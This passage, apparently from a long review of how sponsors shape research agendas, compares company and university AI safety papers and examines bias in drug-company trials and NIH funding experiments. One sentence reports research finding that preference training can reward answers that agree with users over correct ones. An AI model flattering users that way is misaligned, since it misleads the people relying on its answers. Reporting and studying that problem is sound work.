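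Papers on language processing made up 31% of the company-funded total, and papers on computer vision 27%. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence (2025)* describes earlier work that found companies concentrated on these two fields. But language conferences also supplied about 28% of all the papers in Gnewuch and Ruas's sample, and vision conferences about 27%. At this level, company-funded papers covered roughly the same mix of subjects as the full sample.

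The papers' citations also differed little. Company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for papers with none. Papers that companies did not fund leaned somewhat more towards theory. Gnewuch and Ruas read the similarity as a sign of company influence, since the other groups might have converged on topics that companies favour. That is possible, but the groups would also look alike if companies had no effect. Since a gap between the groups would also be taken as evidence of influence, the comparison can't test for it.

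Acknowledgements miss much of what companies contribute, such as computing power, access to models and staff time. A paper written entirely by a company's employees may acknowledge no funder and so count as unfunded. Counting author affiliations gives a larger figure for industry involvement. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. At least one author had an industry affiliation in 27.65% of them, and the share exceeded a third in 2024. Only 2.68% came exclusively from industry authors, so most papers with an industry author also had authors from outside industry. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences, does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

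Bosten and Kleinberg did not compare topics, though they suggest that others use their data to do so. Most of the earlier studies listed in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research (2026)* also measured how much companies publish or how often others cite their papers. *Towards Industrial Convergence (2025)* reports that some researchers have observed a "narrowing of AI research" as industry expanded. But a field can narrow for other reasons, such as the success of one method.

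### Safety research at companies and universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared topics more closely in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Of the 9,439 papers, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

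To find the safety papers, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing", then had an OpenAI model check the results. A model also assigned each paper to one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment, which means making a system behave as people intend
- risks after deployment
- ethics and bias
- the safety of AI agents, which act with some autonomy
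- interpretability, or explaining how a model works
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

In most of their analysis, they split credit for shared papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

Company safety research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of which happens before a product's release. Universities gave far more attention to ethics and bias. Companies consistently gave low priority to policy and to risks after deployment, but safety as a whole made up a larger share of their generative AI papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

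Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words associated with eight high-risk areas. These words appeared in 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. The table shows their counts and the rates per 1,000 papers, calculated from their totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
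|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Behavioural effects | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

(The text of the paper gives slightly different figures in places, such as 57 medical papers from universities.)

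The gap between 6% and 4% comes entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. In the other five areas combined, companies published about 29 papers per 1,000 and universities about 22. This is mainly because accuracy, which includes AI systems inventing facts, made up twice as large a share of companies' papers. Companies have a commercial reason to study such errors because customers notice them, but they have less reason to publish on how their products might help someone spread false news.

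The keyword method is crude. It counted a paper as medical if the paper mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so it would miss a paper about diagnosis that used none of these words. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers qualified as safety research, so many of them may only have applied AI in a hospital or a bank. The behavioural category includes research on addictive or persuasive systems and on sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with its user. It contains just 22 papers, too few for a meaningful comparison between the two groups. None of the 22 examined addiction or people forming relationships with AI systems, even though lawsuits had accused a chatbot company, Character.ai, of designing addictive products.

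As in social media research, the companies' papers were cited more often. They averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers, for a total of about 120,000 citations against 79,000. A newcomer who started with the most-cited safety papers would learn mostly about alignment and testing.

### Why the topics might differ

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic risks from the models themselves. A company that avoids studying addiction to protect its sales resembles the soda companies, whereas one whose staff sincerely worry about catastrophe is more like the charity that funds only the search for a cure. Strauss and his co-authors also have an agenda. They work on a project that promotes disclosure by AI companies, and charitable foundations paid for their research. They chose to look for what companies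 neglect, though anyone can check their counts without sharing their concerns.

Some of the differences have innocent explanations. Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools, and none of the five companies does, which could account for much of the medical gap. Companies also have good reason to test a model before release, while they can still fix it or hold it back. Universities may do less alignment research because it often requires a large model and the computing power to retrain it. Bosten and Kleinberg report that individual researchers and university laboratories have difficulty meeting such demands, which is one reason they collaborate with companies.

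A shortage of data could likewise explain why universities publish little about how AI systems behave once people are using them. Only the companies have full records of users' conversations and the failures users report. Strauss and colleagues asked two AI models to estimate what share of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with deployed systems. The estimates ranged from 15% to 35% and were about the same for universities as for companies, so even researchers with no product to protect were mostly studying models in the laboratory.

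Companies have the data to study misinformation spread with their products, but relative to their output they publish about a third as much on it as universities do, so a lack of data can't explain the gap. They may hold back because users' conversations are private and because a published record of failures could help somebody sue. Privacy doesn't rule out this kind of research, since Anthropic has built a tool, Clio, that analyses conversations while protecting users' identities. Clio covers people who use Anthropic's own app but leaves out businesses that build products on its models.

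Companies sometimes publish awkward findings about their own products. Anthropic's research on sycophancy found that training on people's preferences can reward a convincing answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. Staff may also study problems in deployed systems without publishing the results. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that the company may be publishing less for competitive reasons. A count of published papers can't show whether companies withheld the missing studies, which would be influence, or never ran them.

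Opening the records to outsiders would help separate these explanations. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give accredited researchers access to logs of how deployed systems behave, with legal protection for both sides. If universities then began publishing many studies of deployed systems, a lack of data had probably held them back. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which lays the groundwork for mandatory access to social media data, may provide an early test.

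## Comparators and endpoints in clinical trials

Categories such as "alignment" or "physical activity" are broad, and coders can disagree about where a paper belongs. The question in a clinical trial is much more exact, because researchers write a protocol in advance that specifies the patients, treatment, comparator, doses and endpoint. Random allocation and scrutiny by regulators also protect the results from bias fairly well. If sponsored trials still favour the sponsor's product almost every time, the choice of question is an obvious possible explanation.

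### Forty-five favourable trials out of 45

Fries and Krishnan (2004), in *Equipoise, design bias, and randomized controlled trials*, examined all 45 abstracts from the 2001 American College of Rheumatology meetings that acknowledged drug company funding and reported a randomised trial of the sponsor's drug with a clinical endpoint. In all 45, the sponsor's drug worked better than the placebo or rival treatment, so anyone who knew who had funded a trial could have predicted its outcome.

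This poses a problem for the principle, held by many ethicists, that doctors may randomly assign patients to a trial's treatments only when there is *equipoise*, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. On the strictest reading, each treatment must have a 50% chance of being the better one.

The trials seemed well run, so Fries and Krishnan doubted that poor science explained the pattern. Thirty-two of the 45 had a placebo arm, and earlier studies had probably suggested that the drug would beat a placebo. Twenty-two comparisons involved an active drug (some trials had both kinds of comparator), and three of those trials re-reported earlier ones with different endpoints, such as cost. Fries and Krishnan accepted that *publication bias*, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones, might have contributed. But they attributed the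 pattern mainly to *design bias*, in which a company uses what it already knows about a drug to design a trial that will probably succeed.

Fries had often taken part in the design process, in which company staff and consultants discuss what they know about the drug and its competitors, then choose the patients, doses, length, endpoints and comparators that are likely to produce a positive result and satisfy the regulator. Fries and his coauthor wrote that a company won't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a trial unless it can predict success with considerable certainty.

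Their account combines two practices with very different consequences. A company can win most of its later trials by dropping its weak drugs early, even if it sets hard tests, or by setting easy tests that mediocre drugs can pass. Either practice could produce 45 favourable results out of 45, so readers can't tell from the count how much each contributed.

### Whether unseen trials explain it

Felson and Glantz (2004), in *A surplus of positive trials*, replied that publication bias was a more likely explanation. Even a drug that works will sometimes fail a trial by chance. Researchers commonly design trials with 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. The chance that 45 such trials all succeed is 0.8⁴⁵, or about 1 in 23,000. If the 45 favourable trials were 80% of those that companies ran, companies ran about 56, and about 11 failures never appeared at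 the meetings.

The argument depends heavily on the trials' statistical power. If each trial had a 95% chance of success, all 45 would succeed about one time in ten. Trials of an effective drug against a placebo may well have that much power, especially when companies enrol extra patients to check safety. But this calculation also assumes that every drug worked, and it's hard to believe that companies never tested one that didn't.

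Fries and Krishnan had cited a study of cancer trials in which researchers published 81% of positive trials and 70% of negative ones. At those rates, if half of all trials were positive, about 54% of the published ones would be. That is far below 100%, so publication bias of that size can't have produced the result alone. Felson and Glantz thought the bias was often much larger, and cited a review of ovarian cancer chemotherapy in which the treatment appeared to save lives until researchers added the unpublished trials. They also suspected that some of the 45 results were less clear-cut than their abstracts implied, because a team that tests many outcomes can usually find one that looks good.

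Both sides were probably partly right. Companies tested drugs they expected to do better than the comparator, which was often a placebo, and some failures went unreported. Felson and Glantz accepted all of Fries and Krishnan's explanations and disputed only how much each mattered.

### The case for designing trials to succeed

Fries and Krishnan didn't think design bias was necessarily bad. They asked how else a company should design its trials, since nobody benefits from large trials of unpromising drugs. Dropping weak drugs early exposes fewer patients to them and makes research cheaper.

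Fries and Krishnan proposed replacing equipoise with a test of whether patients can expect to benefit from joining the trial. Suppose usual care reduces arthritis pain by 20% and a new drug will probably reduce it by 40%. A patient with an even chance of getting either can expect a 30% reduction, which is better than usual care, even though everyone running the trial believes the new drug is superior. Some placebo trials would fail this test. If usual care reduces pain by 30%, and patients must give it up for an even chance of a placebo (10%) or the new drug (40%), they can expect only a 25% reduction. Fries and Krishnan would still let an informed patient accept that loss, perhaps to help others.

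Felson and Glantz objected that nobody knows these percentages in advance, and that the people estimating them would have a stake in the drug's success. If companies could predict their results every time, a trial would have no controversy to settle and no justification. In *Ethics of randomised controlled trials* (2004), an ethicist at Imperial College London added that a good bet need not be the best one available. A doctor who believes the new drug is better does less than her best for a patient when she lets chance decide whether he gets it.

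The same ethicist pointed out that if a drug in late trials probably works, the trial should measure how well it works and what problems it causes. This answers Fries and Krishnan's question about how else to design trials. They make a reasonable case for the interests of the company and the trial's participants. But a doctor choosing among several effective drugs learns little from another trial showing that a drug works better than a placebo. A company could instead test the same promising drug against a strong competing drug.

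### Choosing the rival's dose

Even a trial that compares a drug with a competitor may favour the sponsor. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, studied trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with one another. They searched the medical literature up to September 2003 and the proceedings of several conferences, and found 42 reports. Two doctors then read 30 industry-sponsored abstracts with the drug names and doses masked. They agreed every time on which drug came out ahead, and in 27 abstracts it was the sponsor's. Of 21 reports on five pairs of competing drugs, all but three favoured the sponsor's drug.

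Heres and colleagues searched the full reports for design choices that could have produced this pattern, and doses stood out. By the mid-1990s there was evidence that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses caused movement problems without any extra benefit. Its maker ran trials at 2 to 6 mg, but competitors consistently used higher doses, some up to 12 mg. Some trials against competing drugs capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Olanzapine also has an advantage in short trials because patients can start it at full strength, while doctors must raise the dose of risperidone or clozapine gradually.

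The researchers called this analysis speculative, because only repeating a trial with a better dose would show whether the dose had changed the result. They found most of the problems subtle and saw no sign that companies had set out to mislead. The sponsored trials were often better run than the nine without company funding, some of which had as few as nine patients per group. The researchers suggested, among other remedies, that a company ask its competitor to recommend a dose for the competing drug.

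Whether a badly chosen dose counts as agenda-setting depends on what the researchers claim. A trial of olanzapine against 12 mg of risperidone can be sound evidence about that dose, but it is poor evidence that olanzapine is better than risperidone in general, just as studies of insensitive rats were poor evidence that bisphenol A is harmless.

Rivalry between companies did help in this case. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine beat risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone beat quetiapine, so the results did not form the circle in Heres and colleagues' title. Each company had paid for trials that suited it, so some of the biases probably cancelled out. Dose also mattered, since clozapine beat risperidone only at more than 400 mg a day, and Heres and colleagues had criticised several trials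 that kept the average dose of clozapine below that level.

Companies with newer schizophrenia drugs had little reason to test whether those drugs were better than the cheap older ones. The US National Institutes of Health paid for a trial of that question, CATIE, according to Patient Care's *Old or new schizophrenia treatments modestly effective*. The trial compared four newer drugs with an older one, perphenazine, and measured how long patients stayed on their treatment. Patients on perphenazine did not stop significantly sooner than patients on any of the newer drugs. Critics disputed the doses in this publicly funded trial as well. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports that patients on ziprasidone took about 113 mg a day, 30% less than the equivalent of the olanzapine patients' dose.

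### Who pays for comparisons between drugs

Companies fund many trials that compare active treatments. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015) examined a random half of the 20,088 records found in a search for randomised trials published in 2011. It included the 319 trials that compared active treatments in at least 100 people. Companies funded 182 of these, which enrolled 82% of the participants across the 319 trials.

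Companies rarely fund such trials together. Only 23 of the 182 had more than one company sponsor, and only three of those compared treatments owned by different sponsors. In most of the others, the sponsors shared ownership of a product or one of them owned both treatments. Flacco and colleagues mapped these partnerships using a method from a 2010 study by Lathyris and colleagues, which had reported that a single manufacturer usually sponsored the trial of its own product and that companies seemed to avoid sponsoring trials with rivals. Joint sponsorship by rivals matters because each company would presumably insist on a fair dose of its own drug.

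The new treatment came out favourably in 82% of company-funded trials and 63% of the rest. Some of this difference comes from *non-inferiority trials*, which are easy to win. The new drug doesn't have to do better than the old one, as it would in an ordinary superiority trial, but only to be no worse by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. Heres and colleagues criticised trials in which a drug could pass by keeping just over 60% of its rival's effect. If the rival lowers a symptom score by 20 points, the researchers need only rule out that the new drug lowers it by less than about 12.

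Of the 57 company-funded trials in Flacco's sample that tested for non-inferiority or equivalence, 55 succeeded. Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016) replied in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials* that such trials nearly always succeed. In their own set of 175 non-inferiority comparisons, 83% were favourable, and the source of funding made no important difference. This suggests that the design accounts for most of the 55 successes. Companies used it in 29% of their trials, compared with 18% of trials with only non-profit funding, so the sponsor's effect came partly through the choice of question. Testing for non-inferiority can be reasonable if the new drug is cheaper or safer, since patients might then accept a slightly weaker effect.

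Registered trials are better than published ones for measuring how often companies avoid testing their drugs against rivals' drugs, because some trials are never published. In *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations*, Dunn, Mandl and colleagues (2013) examined 228 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials. The trials had 63,699 actual or expected participants and treated children for six conditions, including epilepsy, depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Only 25 of the 228 (11%) compared a drug with another drug. Another 45% used a placebo, and the rest used neither. Drugs were compared in 8% of trials with industry money and 17% of trials without it, a barely statistically significant difference (P = 0.04).

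If industry had compared drugs as often as other sponsors did, about 26 of its 152 trials would have included such a comparison instead of 12. More than four-fifths would still have lacked one, so the sponsor is only part of the explanation. Regulators don't require comparisons with active drugs before approving a new one, and some conditions have few established drugs to compare. None of the 47 autism trials compared two drugs, although most had no industry funding. A lack of established drugs is a less convincing explanation for epilepsy. More than half of the drugs in the epilepsy trials already had US approval for seizures, yet only two of the 38 trials compared drugs, and neither had industry funding.

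### Three drugs and a missing trial

A hypothetical example shows how sound trials can leave a doctor with the wrong advice. Drugs A and B are new and under patent, while C is an old drug that any manufacturer can make. The illness has a mild form and a severe form. The table shows how many more patients per 100 recover on each drug than on a placebo, and the result of each drug's only trial.

| Drug | True benefit, mild illness | True benefit, severe illness | Patients in its trial | Trial result |
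|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | Mild | 20 |
| B | 15 | 10 | Mild | 15 |
| C | 10 | 15 | Severe | 15 |

Apart from chance errors, each trial's result is correct for the patients in it. A doctor who reads all three will probably rank A first and B and C equal second. But for her severely ill patients, the correct order is C, B, A. If she gives them A instead of C, ten more in every 100 will fail to recover.

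A trial of A against C in severe illness would correct her mistake, but nobody has a good reason to pay for it. The maker of A would lose sales, and the manufacturers of C sell it too cheaply to recover the cost. The maker of B would gain more by leaving out C and testing B against A in severe illness, where B would produce five more recoveries per 100 patients. That trial would also be sound, but it would steer doctors to the second-best drug.

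Statisticians can sometimes fill such a gap with an indirect comparison, subtracting one drug's gain over placebo from another's. For A and C, this gives 20 − 15 = 5 in favour of A, which is wrong for both groups of patients because each trial enrolled a different group. For A and B in mild illness, the method gives the right answer, but imprecisely. Suppose 30% of mild patients recover on placebo and each trial has 200 patients per arm. The estimated advantage of A is then 5 recoveries per 100, give or take about 13. A direct trial of A against B with 400 patients would narrow the margin of error to about 10. Matching that indirectly would take nearly 1,500 patients across the two placebo trials instead of 800.

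The ADHD trials that Dunn and colleagues examined covered 22 drugs but directly compared only 13 of the 231 possible pairs. Many of the other pairs are not worth a trial, but doctors can hardly choose well among 22 drugs with so little direct evidence. Companies and other sponsors also seldom funded trials of the same pair. Across all six conditions, researchers compared 21 pairs of drugs, and for 19 of them the funding came only from companies or only from other sponsors, so nobody could check whether the two kinds of sponsor would have reached the same result.

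### Surrogate endpoints and short trials

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as cholesterol for heart attacks. Choosing one before a trial begins is a way of setting the research agenda. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with another statin or a different drug, in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*. In 189 of them, researchers measured only surrogates. From these trials, someone choosing between statins could learn a lot about which lowered cholesterol more, but almost nothing about which prevented more heart attacks, strokes or deaths.

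Surrogate endpoints can mislead badly, as they did when drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats turned out to raise the risk of death. More often they leave out outcomes that matter. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues, 2022) mentions an industry-funded trial in which the diabetes drug rosiglitazone did very well on blood sugar but showed no significant clinical benefit over the alternatives on other outcomes. An endpoint can also measure something real that is of secondary interest to patients. The Imperial College ethicist's example was that patients with knee arthritis may care more about mobility than pain, but trials may not measure mobility.

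Researchers have good reasons to use surrogate endpoints even without pressure from a sponsor. Suppose 10% of patients will die within five years and a drug would prevent a quarter of those deaths. A trial with 80% power to detect this effect needs about 2,000 patients per arm and takes five years. If the same drug lowers cholesterol by half a standard deviation, a trial with about 63 patients per arm can detect the change in weeks.

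Patents also give companies a commercial reason to prefer short trials. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and the company can't sell the drug until its trials are over. If laboratory work and early tests take five years, a three-year trial leaves 12 years of protected sales and a ten-year trial leaves five. (Extensions can restore some of the lost time.) Treatments for early cancer lose the most protected time, because patients live longer and trials that measure survival therefore take longer. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found that private cancer research leans away from projects with long trials, such as prevention and early-stage treatment, and towards late-stage disease. They attributed this to corporate impatience as well as the fixed patent term.

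This can happen without any company hiding or distorting anything. The trials of late-stage drugs may all be sound, and patients with late-stage cancer need treatments too. Budish and his co-authors suggested surrogate endpoints as a possible remedy, because a reliable early measurement would make long projects worth funding. A rule against surrogates might leave even fewer studies of early disease. It seems better to check whether a surrogate has predicted survival in the past, which the one used for the heartbeat drugs had not.

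### Separating design from reporting

Company-funded trials tend to succeed, possibly because companies test likely winners, choose convenient designs and leave failures unpublished. Flacco and colleagues suggest that companies may also run better trials. They conclude that nobody can yet say how much each factor contributes.

The study by Gazendam and colleagues allows a rough estimate for one part of trial design, the choice of a placebo. They collected 157 randomised trials of biologics (drugs that come from living organisms) published in three leading medical journals between 2018 and 2020. Companies funded 120 of the trials. The main result was positive in 85% of the industry-funded trials they could assess, compared with 67% of the others. They report in the text that 78% of industry-funded trials used a placebo or no comparator, compared with 49% of the rest. However, the counts in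 their table give 68% for the industry-funded trials, and their significance test matches that figure.

Industry's greater use of placebos explains little of the 18-point gap in positive results between industry-funded and other trials. Among trials without industry funding, 80% succeeded against a placebo or no treatment and 71% against an active drug, a difference of about nine points. The share of trials using a placebo or no treatment was about 19 percentage points higher for industry, which would account for less than two points of the gap. When the researchers compared only trials with the same type of comparator, they found no significant difference between sponsors, though some groups were small. The reported success rates also can't all be right, because the overall rate for trials without industry funding was reported as 67%, lower than the rate for either comparator.

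This estimate covers only the choice between a placebo and an active drug, not the doses or which rival drug the company picked. It also measures only how often trials succeed. The larger problem with placebo trials may be that doctors don't learn from them whether another treatment would be a better choice, even when a drug repeatedly beats a placebo in fair trials.

Bero and colleagues ran a sharper test by comparing companies with one another in 95 industry-funded statin trials. They treated the statin as the test drug, or the newer statin if a trial compared two. When the test drug's maker funded the trial, the odds of a result favouring that drug were about 20 times as high as in the other trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 93, so the exact figure is uncertain. With an odds ratio of 20, a result that occurred in 10% of trials with one type of sponsor would occur in 69%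 of trials with the other. General differences between industry and academic trials can't explain this, since companies funded all 95. Unequal doses might, because a separate review of 42 statin trials found that almost all compared doses of different strengths. Unfavourable results that were never published might also explain it.

Companies can influence results after a trial begins. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without involvement from the sponsor or a contractor in only one of them. When a sponsor controls the data, outsiders usually can't rule out misuse, though control alone doesn't prove it.

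The evidence that sponsors affect trial design is strongest when it comes from registers, because they list a trial's comparator whether or not its results are published. The gap of 8% against 17% that Dunn and colleagues found therefore can't be the result of companies leaving failed trials unpublished. Sponsors don't differ in every feature of design, however. *A cross-sectional analysis of HIV and hepatitis C clinical trials* found that industry-sponsored trials registered between 2007 and 2010 were as likely as others to randomize patients.

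Registers could also help settle the argument about the 45 rheumatology trials. If Felson and Glantz were right, a similar set of trials today should include some registered trials that failed and that nobody presented at a meeting. By 2011, 86% of the company-funded head-to-head trials in Flacco's sample were on a register, so a researcher could now look for them.

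## Natural experiments with research money

If sponsored and unsponsored researchers study different topics, funding may have led scientists to new questions, or sponsors may have chosen scientists who were already asking them. The cleanest test would be to award grants at random and see whose topics change. Funders rarely do this, so economists look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to a scientist's plans, such as a shortfall in an agency's budget, determines who gets funded.

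### Calls for research on a set topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets many applicants choose their own topics. It also issues calls for proposals on narrow topics, such as pediatric brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each call. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies.

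NIH staff told Myers that the topics of the agency's calls for research have two main sources. Members of Congress ask for research on particular diseases in the annual spending bills, often after patient groups have lobbied them. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, Congress requested work on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for defences against dangerous microbes. Staff also write calls on subjects where the agency has no active grants.

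Either source could bias an estimate of what it costs to move a scientist to a new topic. Congress tends to pick diseases on which progress looks likely, and scientists may move to them for relatively little money. Staff who fill gaps pick subjects that scientists have avoided, perhaps for good reason, so the estimate will be higher than for an average topic. Public priorities can also be lopsided. Coburn, in *Why researchers change direction*, which draws on interviews with 21 biomedical scientists, writes that the shift towards targeting diseases has given some diseases more money than others relative to the harm they cause.

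### How far a scientist has to move

Myers needed a number for the distance between a call and a scientist's earlier work. He used the algorithm that PubMed uses to find related papers. It scores two documents by the topics they share:

similarity of *a* and *b* = the sum, over all topics, of (weight of the topic in *a*) × (weight of the topic in *b*)

A topic's weight in a document rises with the number of times the document mentions it and falls with the square root of how common the topic is in the whole literature. The formula multiplies the topic's weights in the two documents, so a shared topic found in one paper in 10,000 adds 100 times as much to the score as one found in one paper in 100, if the documents mention both topics equally often. Two papers that name the same rare virus are therefore probably related, while sharing the word "patients" is only weak evidence of a connection.

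To illustrate the scale, Myers started from a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys and chose three real papers, spaced one standard deviation apart, as possible next projects. The three, all in virology, were a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, a trial of a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

Myers then looked at who applied. The data cover about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call, and the scientist applied in about 5.5 of every 10,000. The chance of applying rose by about 17.5 in 10,000 if a scientist's past work was one standard deviation closer to the topic, but by only about 4 in 10,000 if the call offered one standard deviation more money. Similarity therefore had roughly four times the effect of money, and the ratio stays between about three and six when Myers measures similarity in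 other ways on the same scale. Most of the response came from scientists whose work was already very close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

A call that offers more money attracts more competitors, which deters some scientists who would otherwise apply. The effect of money therefore looks even weaker if the estimate ignores competition. Myers predicted every scientist's chance of applying, then estimated how many rivals each scientist expected by adding up the competitors' chances. Accounting for this competition raised the estimated effect of money from about 2.4 to about 4 in 10,000.

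### The price of a small change

According to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a scientist would need a fourfold increase in funds, an extra $1 million a year, to move one standard deviation. The published abstract mentions only "a substantial amount of funding", though the article's online appendix still uses the fourfold figure. Awards in Myers's sample averaged about $400,000 in their first year, so a fourfold increase would add about $1.2 million, close to the working paper's sum.

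In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Myers gave the cost in another form. A scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, a common size of change in his data. That is about twice the $1.9 million that an average award paid over its whole life. The two estimates of the cost use different units, so they needn't match.

The working paper and the article also differ on whether calls are worth the cost. In 2018 Myers found the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be quite similar at current levels. By 2020 he thought the extra cost might be more than offset, because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants. This benefit comes from attracting productive scientists, not from raising their productivity.

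Biomedical scientists have good reasons not to change subjects. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a scientist who has spent fifteen years learning to work with one kind of cell can't transfer all of that skill to another. Some of their reluctance surely comes from taste, because people choose subjects they like. Myers's estimate combines these reasons and can't separate the effect of equipment from that of skill or taste.

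### What winning a grant does

Grants may still affect what the winners study, even when switching costs are high. To find out, Myers compared winners with losers. Winners usually had better proposals, which could bias the comparison, so he used a peculiarity of the NIH. Panels organised by scientific subject judge the quality of proposals, but the money comes from institutes that are mostly responsible for particular diseases. Suppose two proposals on bacterial infection are equally good, but one belongs to an institute with plenty of money and the other to an institute that has nearly run out. The first is more likely to get a grant, for reasons unrelated to the science.

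Myers studied 4,949 applications to calls in this way, along with 29,488 to the open competitions. Winners published more than losers of equal quality, and their publications were closer to the aims of the call. In this sense the money set the agenda, since some of the work would not otherwise have been about that topic. Both effects faded after four to five years. The awards paid nearly five times their first-year amount in total, so the effects seem to have lasted about as long as the money.

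The comparison covers only applicants, most of whom were scientists already working close to the topic. It shows that a grant moves their work a little closer to the topic for a while, but not how the same grant would affect a scientist who never considered applying.

Large programmes that run for many years may face the same resistance. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares the European Union's health research programmes with those of the NIH, using both descriptions of funded projects and the resulting papers. It reports clear changes in the projects and more moderate ones in the papers. Scientists can describe their plans in a funder's vocabulary more easily than they can change what they do in the laboratory. Counting topics in grant applications will therefore tend to overstate a funder's effect on knowledge.

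### Sudden cuts to narrow programmes

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) studied the effects of sudden cuts in federal research funding. It used records of every grant at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017 and every employee those grants paid. About 18,000 of these people were linked to tax records, patents and publications. The study identified federal programmes in narrow fields, such as cardiovascular disease research, whose total funding fell suddenly and temporarily by at least 40%. It then compared researchers who had worked in those fields before the cut with researchers whose fields had no such cut, controlling for anything that affected a whole department in a given year.

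After a funding cut, researchers published about 15% fewer papers. The lost papers were more often basic research, and would have drawn more citations and appeared in higher-impact journals. The chance that a researcher founded a high-tech start-up fell by about 80% of its average, mostly among graduate students and postdocs. But the chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, although the extra patents drew fewer citations.

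Private money explains part of this. Federal cuts reduced researchers' total funding by 14%, less than the loss of federal money, because private funding rose by 29% in the fields that received any. Companies usually write contracts that give them rights to the results, while federal grants usually leave the researcher free to publish or to start a company. Of the patents that went to a private firm, more than 40% went to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected if funders and patent owners were matched at random.

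The earlier working paper, *The Color of Money* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2020), examined the federal share of each researcher's funding. A fall in that share led to a matching rise in the private share, though private sponsors did not necessarily replace every dollar. Researchers with a higher federal share were more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company.

The cuts were good natural experiments because they seem to have had little to do with the researchers' merits or with technological opportunities. People who had recently won a grant were hardly affected, as one would expect if money was the cause. Technicians and other staff, who don't choose research topics, showed no effect on any of the three outcomes.

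The results are less clear evidence that sponsors influence which questions get studied. A researcher who takes company money may study the same question as before and patent the answer instead of publishing it, which changes who can use the finding but not the topic. The loss of basic research is better evidence, because it suggests that some questions went unstudied. However, publications fell in about the same proportion as total funding, so a general shortage of money could explain much of the decline, though not the extra patents.

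Babina and colleagues think their findings could generalise to broader cuts in federal funding. It seems plausible that the effects would have the same direction, but much less certain that they would be the same size. When one field loses its money, its researchers can look for private sponsors while other fields keep their funding. If many fields lost money in the same year, they would compete for the same sponsors. Business provides only about 5% of research funding at US universities, so a 29% rise in business funding would add less than 1.5% to the total.

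Cancelling grants could also affect researchers differently from shrinking programmes. In *Written Testimony* to a US House committee, Ginexi (2026) objected to a proposed rule that would let political appointees end NIH grants at any time without cause, even in the middle of a clinical trial. A recent award protected researchers from the earlier cuts but would not protect them under such a rule, so those who were safest in the study of 22 universities could be among the most exposed.

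### Asking researchers what they would do

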